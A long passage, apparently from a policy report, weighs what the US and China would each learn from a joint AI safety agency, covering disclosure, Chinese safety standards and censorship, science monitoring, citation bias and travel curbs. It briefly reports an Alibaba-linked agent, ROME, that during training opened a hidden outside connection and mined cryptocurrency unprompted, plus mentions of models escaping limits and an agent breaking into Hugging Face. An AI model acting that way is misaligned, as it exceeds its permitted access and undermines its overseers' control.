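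Outside testing is weak even at the leading companies. Google DeepMind and OpenAI pay some of their outside testers, which limits those testers' independence. OpenAI disclosed that some outside testing finished only after its staff were already using the model widely. No company in the index had tested its flagship model in a human uplift trial, which compares how well people carry out a dangerous task with and without the model's help. American companies publish much more than Chinese ones, but they leave out some of the most informative tests.

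Disclosure of incidents is patchier, and one of the most revealing cases is Chinese. A December 2025 technical report by researchers working with Alibaba describes how security staff noticed suspicious traffic from the computers training an agent called ROME. The agent had opened a hidden connection to an outside machine and used some of the chips to mine cryptocurrency, although nobody had told it to do either. This is rare public evidence of a model going beyond its instructions during training. But the incident takes up a few paragraphs of a long paper about building agents, and it attracted wide attention only months later. The index's reviewers credited Alibaba with properly handling an incident of this kind.

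### Where the index favours Western companies

Some of the index's criteria favor companies that already report in the Western way. Five of the ten indicators for information sharing concern voluntary statements, codes and surveys. These include the reporting scheme of the G7, which China does not belong to, the European Union's code of practice, and the institute's own survey. Zhipu answered the survey, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not, and neither did two Western companies, xAI and Mistral. Publishing a whistleblower policy also raises a company's score, and Chinese companies have fewer legal and commercial reasons to produce one.

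Even so, Chinese companies could meet many of the criteria if they wished. They could publish the results of a cyber test, for example, even though China is not in the G7. The institute also explained Chinese regulation in each area to reviewers, so that they would not assume a company had no duties just because it had published no policy. This seems to have helped the Chinese companies, since the institute says Zhipu's and Alibaba's ratings largely reflect the regulations they operate under. Mistral came last, which suggests that being Western is not enough to earn a good grade.

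The scores for current harms are a rough check on the bias, because they depend more on how models behave and less on what developers disclose. Zhipu and Alibaba both scored above Meta and xAI in this area. The Chinese companies' low overall scores are therefore partly due to what they don't publish, although DeepSeek also did badly on current harms.

The institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor disclosure from poor practice, so an F for risk assessment could reflect either. The difference matters in judging a joint agency. If Alibaba has run good tests for biological risks and kept them private, it has something valuable to contribute, and the *C* in the marginal-gain formula could be high. If it has never run them, an agency would gain nothing by asking for the results.

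Chinese practice may also be changing. Concordia reported in autumn 2026 that Zhipu had released GLM-5.3 in stages, ByteDance had set up a new safety department and Moonshot had curbed the use of its Kimi models in cyberattacks. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) argues that the Chinese industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a minor concern. But a company can introduce safeguards without publishing the tests that led to them.

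### What "safety" means in Chinese standards

Some Western critics doubt that much of this work is about safety as they mean it. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and officials use it for anything from preventing accidents to protecting Communist Party rule. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, argues that political control comes first. He was responding to Clark and to researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who had seen growing agreement between the two countries on catastrophic risks.

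Colville's main evidence is a set of standards that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued in 2025. Developers must prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 types of risk and update them every month. The list of risks starts with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. In sample questions partly written by a body that helped draft the standards, advocacy of human rights counts as a possible threat to state power. Developers must register a model with the regulator and meet the standards before launching it in China, so they have a strong commercial reason to take these questions seriously.

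To see how the rules work in practice, Colville asked three Chinese models in English to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek recommended none and replied that the government was working hard to preserve the culture of every ethnic group. Alibaba's Qwen3 suggested some programmes but also praised official efforts. Zhipu's model also denied that Taiwan had gone through a "democratization process". This was a very small test, with only three models and a couple of questions, but CAISI found similar censorship in Kimi, and the *Digital Rights Report* (2026) from the advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC) described political restrictions in Chinese models as continuing in July 2026.

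Qwen3Guard shows how one tool can mix the two meanings. Its categories of unsafe text include violence, self-harm, sexual content and "politically sensitive topics". Alibaba defines the last as harmful falsehoods about governments, history or public figures. Although that definition sounds fairly limited, a Western company would want to test how the model applies it to, say, the Tiananmen Square massacre before using the tool to screen customers' conversations.

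The argument is a good reason not to assume that every Chinese "safety test" is about catastrophic risks. It does not show that Chinese researchers ignore those risks, and there is plenty of evidence that they study them. The Shanghai laboratory and Concordia test for loss of control and biological misuse, neither of which has much to do with censorship. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, Chinese researchers have also worked on making AI models of proteins safer and on measuring whether agents copy themselves. In September 2026, China's AI regulator warned about loss of control and about combining AI with biology.

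Official concern has limits, however. In late 2025, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that very advanced AI might escape human control, but gave the risk medium-to-low priority because it thought a loss of control was unlikely soon (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #24*). The same think tank found that most of the coding models it tested lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. When American executives called for slower development in September 2026, the Chinese Foreign Ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*).

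The two sides of this dispute are mostly describing different documents. The political requirements are in standards that companies must meet before launch, while most of the work on catastrophic risks is in research papers, voluntary frameworks and official guidance. In its 2024 guidance, for example, the regulator urged developers to watch for models that could deceive people or help make biological weapons, but it did not require a test for either. A Chinese company could therefore pass every required test without learning whether its model was dangerous in the way that most worries Western safety researchers. A joint agency would need to ask for tests of specific dangers, because a general request for "safety results" might bring in a lot of material about political content.

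### What officials publish and what they keep

Chinese government bodies publish a good deal about how developers should behave. The most prolific is TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which issued the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2026. It had earlier published a 90-page study of AI agents that describes 11 threats and proposes eight new standards, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. TC260's guidelines on responding to AI emergencies mention frontier risks only briefly.

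These documents are useful for learning what worries Beijing and what Chinese companies may soon have to do. They are much less useful to testers because they rarely contain results for a particular model. The industry ministry's newer work may also focus on everyday problems. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the safety benchmark the ministry was developing in July 2026 addresses data leaks and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

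The China AI Safety and Development Association, seemingly the obvious partner for a joint agency, has mostly brought people together and does not appear to have published model tests comparable to CAISI's. Leading Chinese institutions launched it in Paris in February 2025 as a counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries. At its first major safety session, in Shanghai that July, the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned about the use of AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that the government probably backed the association mainly to gain a place in international discussions.

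Most of the official testing that outsiders know about comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. In July 2025 it released an evaluation of 15 models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, notes that CAICT anonymises most of the results it reports.

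Chinese safety publications lose much of their value when they leave out model names and starting rates. CAICT reported, for instance, that harmful answers from one Chinese reasoning model rose by 200% when testers tried to provoke them. It didn't name the model, so users can't protect themselves and other researchers can't check the finding. It also didn't give the starting rate, so the rise could have been from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%. CAICT was more open about DeepSeek's R1. In a joint test with the technology company Ant Group, it found that 6% of the model's written reasoning touched on sensitive categories.

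CAICT depends on companies volunteering their models, and anonymity probably encourages them to take part. A rule that exposed every bad result might leave it with fewer models to test. But CAICT presumably knows which models failed and on which questions, so it could share those details with a joint agency without repeating any tests.

The Cyberspace Administration holds another large set of unpublished results. Developers give it safety assessments when they register their models, and it publishes lists of approved services but not the assessments. Much of this material probably concerns political content and would not interest a Western tester. Some Chinese oversight also leaves less of a written record. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan, cited in ChinAI, explained that China does not require regular red-teaming of frontier models and relies mainly on researchers' ethics and prompt reports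 to the government. Those reports would be more useful than the registration files if they describe real failures, but outsiders cannot tell how many exist.

The American government also withholds test results, but CAISI names the Chinese models it reports on. Chinese official testers have published nothing as thorough on American models, although they could publish such reports on at least open-weight models such as Llama and any closed models they can reach through a public service.

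In 2026, TC260 set up a working group on AI safety led by Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its vice-chairs include people from CAICT and a research institute of the police ministry. At the group's first meeting on 31 March, Zhou proposed exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's evaluation results, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Mutual recognition would require each side to see the other's questions, scoring rules and failed cases, with the models named. CAICT does not publish that much detail, even for readers in China.

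## Which side is better at finding and using the other's work

Even if China and the West published equally useful research, the side that read more of the other's would learn more. Some American critics think that side is China. Most Chinese scientists can read English, while few Western scientists read Chinese, and the Chinese state employs people to follow foreign science. Pointing to the models and papers China releases does not answer this version of the complaint.

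### China's system for following foreign science

Much of what English-speaking readers know about the Chinese system comes from William Hannas and Huey-meei Chang of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In *China's Access to Foreign AI Technology* (2019), they judged that the main ways China obtains foreign AI knowledge are not illegal, though people outside China may be unaware of most of the transfers. These include joint research, study abroad, recruitment of foreign experts, and a system that monitors scientific literature around the clock.

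That system grew out of rules from 1958 and helped China develop nuclear weapons. The pair's later report for CSET puts the system's staff at about 100,000, spread across separate but linked organisations at every level of government. Collectors gather papers, patents and technical standards, and analysts turn them into reports for officials and other "customers". The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China does this work for civilians, and a similar centre serves the armed forces.

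Chinese diplomats also look for potential foreign partners. CSET examined 642 reports, roughly two a week, that science officers in Chinese embassies and consulates filed from 2015 to 2020. The officers described promising foreign companies, universities and researchers, and judged how likely each was to work with a Chinese partner.

The evidence is better on the system's size than on its usefulness. The figure of 100,000 covers every science and is China's own, according to Hannas's 2023 testimony to a House panel, reported by The Washington Times (2023). The Chinese word *qingbao* means both information and intelligence, so the total may include many people whom Americans would call librarians. Hannas and Chang describe much of the wider network as "disorganized and duplicative", and say it is unclear how far anyone coordinates it. They usually could not trace technology collected for a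 particular state project back to the office that ordered the collection. They also favour a larger American monitoring effort, which gives them some reason to stress how good the Chinese one is.

Their research predates the current generation of AI. The best Chinese laboratories probably have little need for the state's collectors, as Moonshot's quick adoption of the Muon training method suggests. The state's collection system may matter more to officials, military institutes and smaller companies, which have fewer people who can spot an important paper.

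### Western efforts to follow China

The United States once had a well-known public source of translations, the Foreign Broadcast Information Service. Its successor's material is now available only on government-approved computers (Cheng, *China, Open-Source Information, and Transparency*, 2020). According to Senator Baldwin's office, the only American organisations with significant money for this kind of translation belong to the intelligence services, and outsiders cannot easily see their work.

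In April 2024 members of Congress from both parties proposed a bill to create a public translation centre. Its House sponsor, Joaquin Castro, warned against a position where "our competitors know more about us than we know about them", Han reported in the South China Morning Post. The bill is now defunct, according to AGORA's *Open Translation Center Act* (2024). *Establishing a new open-source National Science and Technology Analysis Center*, a memo by Chhabra, Hannas and two colleagues, proposes a separate national centre to analyse foreign science. It notes that the American share of the world's research spending has fallen from over two-thirds in 1960 to less than a third, so Americans now have far more foreign work to follow.

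Outside government, a few specialists do much of the work of finding and translating Chinese material, such as Concordia AI, Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter and CSET's own translators. Georgetown's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) also offers Scout, a free tool that collects, tags and summarises Chinese articles on technology, though only from a selection of sources. ETO's *Introducing Scout* gives three reasons why foreigners miss this material: there is too much of it, they have never heard of many of the leading outlets, and most of it is in Mandarin.

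Comparing these few groups with 100,000 Chinese staff exaggerates the difference, because American intelligence agencies also read an undisclosed amount of Chinese material. But a safety researcher at a Californian company gets little from translations kept on a classified network. American companies follow Chinese model releases closely, as Meta did with DeepSeek's, but have less commercial reason to read a standards committee's guidance on AI emergencies.

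### Do American scientists overlook Chinese research?

Citations give a rough measure of whose work scientists use. Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2022), in *Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?*, examined chemistry, a field in which China has long been strong. They identified 751 of the world's most prolific chemists outside the United States, 156 of them in China, and collected 78,541 articles those chemists published from 2000 to 2018.

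Across chemistry, Chinese articles received an average of 0.94 citations each from American papers, while articles from other foreign countries received 1.92. The Chinese work could simply have been newer or worse. To rule this out, the economists matched 6,905 articles by the leading Chinese chemists with 9,287 by leading chemists elsewhere. Matched articles had appeared in the same journal in the same year, had similar numbers of authors, and came from chemists at similar career stages. They had also received similar numbers of citations from outside the United States, adjusted for scientists' tendency to cite their compatriots.

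The economists then used software that compares titles, abstracts and keywords to find later American papers on closely related subjects. On average, such a paper had a 3.2% chance of citing an article in the sample. The chance was 28% lower, or about 0.9 percentage points, if the article was Chinese. This gap stayed about the same throughout the period, and articles from other leading chemistry nations showed no significant gap.

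Prejudice against Chinese people does not seem to explain the discount, because chemists with Chinese names who worked outside China had none. Language does not seem to explain it in any simple way either, because the articles were in English and those from English-speaking countries had no advantage. Personal connections mattered more. Training in the United States cut a Chinese chemist's discount by about half, and American researchers with Chinese names cited Chinese work as readily as other foreign work.

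A brief check of citations by Chinese chemists supports the American complaint. They cited American research at least as much as research from other countries, and possibly slightly more. Among chemists, then, only the American side seems to neglect the other's work.

Citations are an imperfect sign of learning, because a chemist may learn from a Chinese paper and cite someone else. The main test also counted only papers whose authors all worked in the United States, which left out the collaborations where Americans were most likely to know about Chinese work.

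The same economists later covered more fields. Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025), in *Paper tiger?*, analysed 202 million citations to articles in 461 leading journals and defined a country's home bias as

home bias = share of its citations that come from home − its share of the world's papers

Chinese articles received 57.2% of their citations from China, which produced about 14.9% of the papers. The difference between the two, China's home bias, was 42.3 points, compared with 15.9 for the United States. China had the largest bias in 18 of 20 fields, including computer science. Foreigners may cite Chinese work too little, or Chinese scientists may cite one another too much, perhaps to please colleagues who review their grant proposals. The chemistry results suggest that foreign neglect explains at least part of the bias.

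### Is AI different from chemistry?

Neither analysis tests AI separately, and the second covers journals, whereas AI researchers publish mostly at conferences and on free preprint sites. The discount is probably smaller in AI, because Chinese laboratories write their main technical reports in English and often release code or weights. An American can therefore try a method without first deciding whether to trust its authors, as Western developers did with DeepSeek's GRPO.

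Researchers' choice of models also looks fairly balanced. Wired analysed more than 5,000 NeurIPS papers and, according to The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026), found that more than 100 from Chinese institutions relied on Meta's Llama and more than 60 by American authors used Alibaba's Qwen. Those counts aren't adjusted for how many papers each country produced, but they suggest that American AI researchers do pay attention to Chinese work.

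But famous models are an easy test. Almost everyone in AI heard about DeepSeek's R1, while a paper from a university team in Hefei on a new test for deceptive behaviour has to compete for attention with thousands of others. GRPO itself got much less attention in the year before R1 made it famous. Applying the chemistry discount to ordinary safety papers is only a guess, though it may be a reasonable one.

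### Language and databases

English is the main language of science, so Chinese researchers do most of the work of overcoming the language barrier. A survey cited in *AI's Talent for Translation Lowers Language Barriers* found that non-native English speakers can take up to 91% longer to read a paper and 51% longer to write one. Chinese scientists can read Western work because they have already put a lot of effort into learning English, mostly at school and university. Few Americans have put similar effort into learning Chinese.

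The language barrier hardly matters to Americans for technical AI papers, because the most important ones are in English. It matters more for draft standards, government test reports, theses and articles in Chinese journals. Many of these are in the China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), a commercial database estimated to hold over 90% of the scholarly work published in China.

On 1 April 2023 the Chinese journal portal CNKI cut off foreign universities' access to some of its collections. These included theses, conference papers, patents, statistical yearbooks and census data, according to Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal 'damages knowledge'* (2023). *The Joint Statement on CNKI Suspension* (2023), from the Society for Chinese Studies Librarians, says China's internet regulator had imposed new oversight requirements the month before the cutoff.

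The cut did not last as long as many people feared. By April 2024, foreign subscribers could again download theses, conference papers and yearbooks, though not patents, according to *Access to Certain CNKI Content Types Restored* (2024), a notice from East View, the database's American distributor. But the episode showed that Beijing can close the collection at short notice, which libraries abroad cannot easily plan around.

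Analysts who need the data in bulk have had more lasting trouble. CSET once included CNKI in its counts of AI research to avoid missing papers in Chinese. ETO's *Documentation* for its Research Almanac says Chinese policies have since made such data hard to obtain, so the Almanac covers only articles with an English title or abstract. Georgetown's figure of 12% for the share of AI safety articles with Chinese authors may be too low for the same reason.

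Machine translation has removed much of the remaining difficulty. For some widely used languages it is now almost as good as professional translation, and a tester who has a Chinese standard can get a readable English version in minutes. Mistakes still matter in technical and legal documents. For example, *anquan* can mean either safety or security, and choosing the wrong one could make a rule about censorship read like one about dangerous models.

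Translation software does not help a reader who does not know that a document exists. Western researchers' difficulty is increasingly in finding the relevant material rather than reading it, and AI tools that search Chinese sources may soon reduce that difficulty too.

### Researchers who move

Much of what a good tester knows is unwritten and passes between colleagues, so where people work matters. In the best-known count of AI researchers, based on papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2022, the American think tank MacroPolo found that 38% of the top researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Those shares may have changed since then.

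Most of these people have stayed. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment looked at 100 leading Chinese researchers who had been at American institutions in 2019, and found that 87 still were. Some do return, including a few very senior researchers. In December 2025, Tencent made Yao Shunyu, formerly of OpenAI, its chief AI scientist.

China also depends less on returning researchers than it once did. Scholars at Stanford's Hoover Institution examined the careers of about 200 researchers who co-wrote DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China. About a quarter had spent time at an American institution.

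American laboratories employ many people who read Chinese, know how Chinese laboratories work and have former classmates there, while Chinese laboratories employ few Americans. Comparisons of translation budgets don't capture this American advantage. But the laboratories hired these researchers to build and study models, not to summarise Chinese standards, and some may avoid professional contact with China for fear of suspicion. The US Justice Department's China Initiative, which began in 2018, investigated several hundred scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues. Qiu and colleagues cite research suggesting that it harmed American and Chinese scientists about equally.

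### Writing papers together

Joint research gives both sides some of this contact. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) charts the foreign co-authors of American AI safety papers. China overtook Britain as the largest source in 2017 and has stayed ahead. The chart leaves out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so it does not cover the period of the most recent tensions. Most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. In Wired's NeurIPS sample, about 3% of papers, or roughly 150, involved both American and Chinese institutions.

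Sharing a laboratory can have larger effects than sharing a paper. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998, and its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. In 2015 a team at the laboratory led by Kaiming He invented residual networks, which made it practical to train much deeper models. AI developers everywhere now use these networks. China gained trained people and Microsoft gained residual networks, so it is hard to say which side learned more.

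### Beijing's limits on travel

China has made this kind of contact harder in 2026. In May, Bloomberg reported that government agencies had begun requiring top AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before travelling abroad. The requirement applies to people doing advanced work that officials consider strategically important, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). Beijing had long imposed similar limits on nuclear scientists, executives of state companies and some university researchers.

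New Chinese rules that took effect on 15 September allow exit bans on people whom officials consider a danger to the country's industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Later that month, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval to travel abroad, even for a short holiday. 吳 (2026), in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* ("Ever wider: exit controls on China's AI and chip talent"), describes this as an approval system rather than a blanket ban and says officials expect to add more names. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources for the approval system, so its extent is uncertain.

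China's travel limits are meant to stop knowledge leaving the country, but they also reduce what China learns, because an engineer who cannot attend a conference in San Diego cannot question the Americans there. The engineer can still read their papers in English, but an American who wanted to learn from the engineer may have no substitute for the conversation, especially if the engineer's work is unpublished. The limits therefore probably hurt the West more. However, they could benefit the West by driving some ambitious researchers to leave China early in their careers, before officials consider them important.

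### Which side has the greater capacity?

China is probably better at finding and reading the other side's published work. The best evidence is that Chinese scientists can read English and that, in chemistry, Western researchers neglect Chinese work but not the reverse. The 100,000 collectors are weaker evidence, since nobody has shown how much of what they gather reaches an AI laboratory. The leading American laboratories are at least as good as the Chinese ones at understanding and applying what they read. China's advantage is therefore small for well-known technical work and larger for minor papers and documents in Chinese.

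This partly supports the American complaint, but it also means that China has less to gain from an agency that points its members to published work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each side has published 100 units of useful safety knowledge, and that unaided, China would find 90 of the West's units and the West 60 of China's. If an agency showed each side the rest, and China absorbed 90% of what was new to it and the West 50%, China would gain 9 units and the West 20. The West would gain more as long as it absorbed more than 22.5%.

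It might well absorb that little, because whatever kept Western researchers from finding Chinese work could also keep them from using it. Translation helps if the obstacle is language, but researchers who are too busy, or who doubt that the work is any good, won't read an agency's translated summaries either. The chemistry results point towards this second problem, since Americans neglected articles that were already in English. The material may also be worth less than the example assumes, because many of the Chinese documents that Westerners miss are official guidance with few test results.

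The need for translation is a weak argument for a joint agency, because Western governments could pay for translation themselves. Congress could revive the 2024 bill, and a small team of bilingual researchers could cover most Chinese safety publications. If nobody did this, an agency would still help, but its supporters would have to explain why they preferred the harder option.

Personal contact is a better argument for exchange. In chemistry, researchers with personal links to the other country overcame much of the neglect of its work, and no government can create those links alone. An agency that had Chinese and Western testers work together for months could make each side more willing to use the other's published work, and the West has more of that work left to discover. But the Chinese testers worth meeting may now need permission to travel. If Beijing sent diplomats instead, the West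 would lose most of this benefit, while Chinese officials could still report back on what the Western testers had said.

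## Who would learn more in a joint agency

Who would learn more depends mainly on what the agency circulates. Chinese members would probably learn more about testing and safeguarding powerful models, while Western members would probably learn more about what the Chinese side is doing. If members shared only incident reports and ways of checking each other's claims, the exchange would be roughly even.

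### What the agency might circulate

The table covers six kinds of information that members might share. The entries are judgements based on the evidence so far, because nobody has measured any of this.

| Kind of information | Who withholds more | Who could use it more | Would it help build stronger models? | Who would probably learn more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation methods | The West, mostly as tacit knowledge | China | Yes, where testers draw out a model's best performance | China |
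| Test results for unreleased models | The West | China | A little, by revealing what is possible | China |
| Incident reports | Unclear | Both | Rarely | Neither |
| Safeguard techniques | The West for closed models, neither for open-weight models | China | Indirectly, by making models easier to sell | China, by a smaller margin |
| Verification methods | Neither has much | Both | Rarely | Neither |
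| Knowledge of the other side's programme | China | The West | Not directly, though it can guide a rival's plans | The West |

China would gain most from evaluation methods, since its companies publish very few tests for dangerous abilities and may not have run many. In *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, a Foreign Affairs essay, Knight and Singer (2026) argue that the two countries can share how they look for risks without sharing what they find. The countries could discuss how to organise a red team, for example, or when to use a model instead of a human expert to probe another model. They could also discuss how to run experiments in which people with different levels of training attempt harmless laboratory procedures in place of dangerous ones, with and without a model's help. Each side would keep its most effective prompts and its biological expertise to itself.

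Withholding the best prompts for American tests is sensible, but a Chinese team that copied a test without them would probably draw out less of the model's ability and could wrongly conclude that the model was safe.

Results for unreleased models are sensitive for a different reason. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown software flaws and that the company would not release it to the public. Instead, Anthropic let selected organisations use Mythos to protect their own systems through a scheme called Project Glasswing. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that by July the scheme covered 150 organisations in 15 countries but no Chinese institution. It also reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

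Every Chinese laboratory learned from Anthropic's announcement that such a model was possible, though not how to build one. An earlier, private warning through a joint agency would have given Chinese hospitals and banks more time to prepare, but also given Chinese laboratories more time to catch up. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) is named after this problem.

Incident reports are the most evenly balanced of the six. Both countries have had models escape their limits, and both have companies that are reluctant to discuss it. Help can also come from either side. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) reports that an open-weight model from China's Zhipu helped contain the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face. Xiao, a deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University, also warns that a government might mistake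 an accident for an attack and retaliate. A short alert could prevent this.

Safeguards are more complicated, because the two countries' companies release their models differently. American companies that run closed models have years of experience spotting and blocking misuse on their own services. Knight and Singer would let the two sides discuss content filters, usage restrictions and other tools that sit outside a model, but not methods that require access to its inner workings. Such filters do little for open-weight models, since users can leave them out. MacCarthy and Schonander call the security of open models an unsolved technical problem, so neither side has a solution to share. They also warn Washington against using the issue to press China to restrict its open releases.

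### Which subjects are safest to share

The 2025 paper by Bucknall and colleagues, led from Oxford, examines what a government risks by working with a rival on technical AI safety. The paper identifies four risks:

- The research could make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways.
- It could help the rival more than it helps the government's own side.
- It could expose other national secrets. To judge whether a model could attack a power grid, for instance, testers may need to know where the grid is weak.
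- A dishonest partner could hide a backdoor in software that the two sides build together, or misuse computers they share.

The paper applies these risks to four areas of work, and finds verification mechanisms and shared protocols easier for rivals than infrastructure and evaluations.

Verification means checking a claim that someone has already made, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. The checker needs to learn only whether the claim is true. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries fly over one another's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution, so the inspected side knows in advance what the inspectors can see. The comparison is imperfect, because an inspector in a data centre may also notice its security systems, and a rival that helped design the checking equipment could build in a way to cheat. Bucknall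 and colleagues suggest developing the equipment in public and paying outsiders to find its flaws.

Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a shared definition of an AI incident or a list of steps a company should take before releasing a model. They mostly record what both sides already know, so writing them together reveals little. The main danger is political, since governments and companies often try to shape international standards in their own favour.

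Infrastructure includes shared computers and software for safety research. A computer cluster that runs safety experiments can also train a model that designs weapons, and it gives a hostile partner more to tamper with. The risk varies a good deal, however, since general testing software such as Britain's Inspect is already public and reveals no secrets.

Evaluations are riskier mainly because of elicitation, the methods testers use to get a model's best performance. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks. Testers used the technique to measure what models could do, and developers later built it into some of their products. A precise test of a dangerous ability could also help someone build a model with that ability, by measuring their progress. Tests for bias or false statements carry much less risk.

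These rankings are the reasoned opinions of 22 researchers, none of whom listed a Chinese institution, and the paper does not test them against past exchanges. By design, it also leaves out the benefits of cooperation, which matters here because the safest subjects may be the least informative. Protocols are safe to discuss largely because both sides already know the material, so *p* in the marginal-gain formula is close to 1 and neither side learns much. Verification is more promising because neither side has good methods yet, and two groups that build a method together are more likely to trust it.

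### When a safety method improves the product

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard example of a safety method that also made AI more useful. Researchers developed it partly to train models towards goals that are hard to write down as rules. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model it had trained this way to answers from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Later that year the company used the method to train ChatGPT. Bucknall and colleagues cite it as a "capability externality", an improvement in safety that also improves performance.

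If a joint agency had existed in 2017 and its American members had shared this method at the first meeting, critics could fairly have said they were helping China build better products. But OpenAI and DeepMind published the method that year, so the agency would have added little. A similar method that an American laboratory has kept private is a harder case. Its inventors may not know how commercially valuable it is when they decide whether to share it.

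A safety method can help a model's developer commercially even if it doesn't make the model more capable. A bank will choose a model that reliably follows instructions over a slightly more capable one that sometimes leaks customers' details. No agency could therefore guarantee that its members' safety work had no commercial value, but it could avoid the methods that most obviously make models more capable, as Knight and Singer propose.

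### Why Washington might learn more

Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat who was senior export-control attaché in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, thinks Washington has good reason to talk for the sake of talking. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that she told an Asia Society event in July 2026 that talks give the United States "visibility into where China is going" with AI, including its successes and failures. Her argument fits the evidence on withheld information quite well. China's official testers usually leave out the names of the models that failed, its regulator keeps companies' safety assessments, and many of its leading engineers need permission to travel. An American official who met those engineers regularly could learn things that are not available to download.

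Chu also asked whether Americans wanted to lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Chinese officials can read that remark, and if they think American members have come to look for weaknesses, they will send people who know little or are allowed to say little. An agency's value for intelligence therefore depends on nobody treating intelligence as its main purpose.

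Knight and Singer argue that Washington would benefit from the exchange, but their evidence suggests that China would learn more about testing. They write that China lacks America's technical infrastructure for measuring and reducing catastrophic risks, and that it should build more of its own to make engagement worthwhile. They still want the exchange because a dangerous Chinese model could harm Americans.

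### Why Beijing might learn more

If both sides reported everything they knew about the next generation of models, China would learn more. American models have led Chinese ones by about seven months on average, so at any given time American laboratories have probably seen some abilities and failures that Chinese laboratories have not. American laboratories also hold back some of their strongest models and test them more thoroughly.

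China also had more to learn when American and Chinese scientists began working together on nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety, after the two countries' political opening in the early 1970s. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that China was "a latecomer in all and eager to learn", while the United States was ahead in every area. American scientists still wanted the exchange, partly to resume work with Chinese colleagues that the 1949 revolution had interrupted.

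A joint agency would probably circulate less information than either case implies. The case that Beijing would learn more depends on American companies sharing findings they now keep from most of their own customers, and the case for Washington depends on Chinese officials letting foreigners see problems they do not reveal at home. American intelligence agencies also know more about Chinese AI than the public does, so they may already have some of what Chu hopes to learn.

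If both sides shared generously, Beijing would probably learn more overall, because testing methods and results for unreleased models are useful to many laboratories, while knowledge of the other side's programme is useful mainly to governments. If both were cautious, each would learn little, and either could learn more than the other.

### The Geneva talks

The two governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, which also included Commerce Department officials, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024). Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. The other Chinese delegates came from the science and industry ministries, the state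 planning agency, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

Both sides hoped to learn something. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told the South China Morning Post (2024) that China joined such talks partly to gain insight and influence. The AP reported on the day of the meeting that American experts thought it might offer a glimpse of Beijing's thinking on AI.

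Neither government's public account mentions an exchange of test results, incident data or testing methods. The White House wrote that the two sides had described their approaches to AI safety and that the Americans had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China* notes that the White House spokesperson did not say what kind of misuse. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account, which the newsletter Geopolitechs translated, China called for the United Nations to lead on AI governance and objected strongly to American restrictions.

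*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that participants described the meeting as frustrating. Four of them said the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser at the time of the meeting, said in the same article that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals to limit a technology as "a trap".

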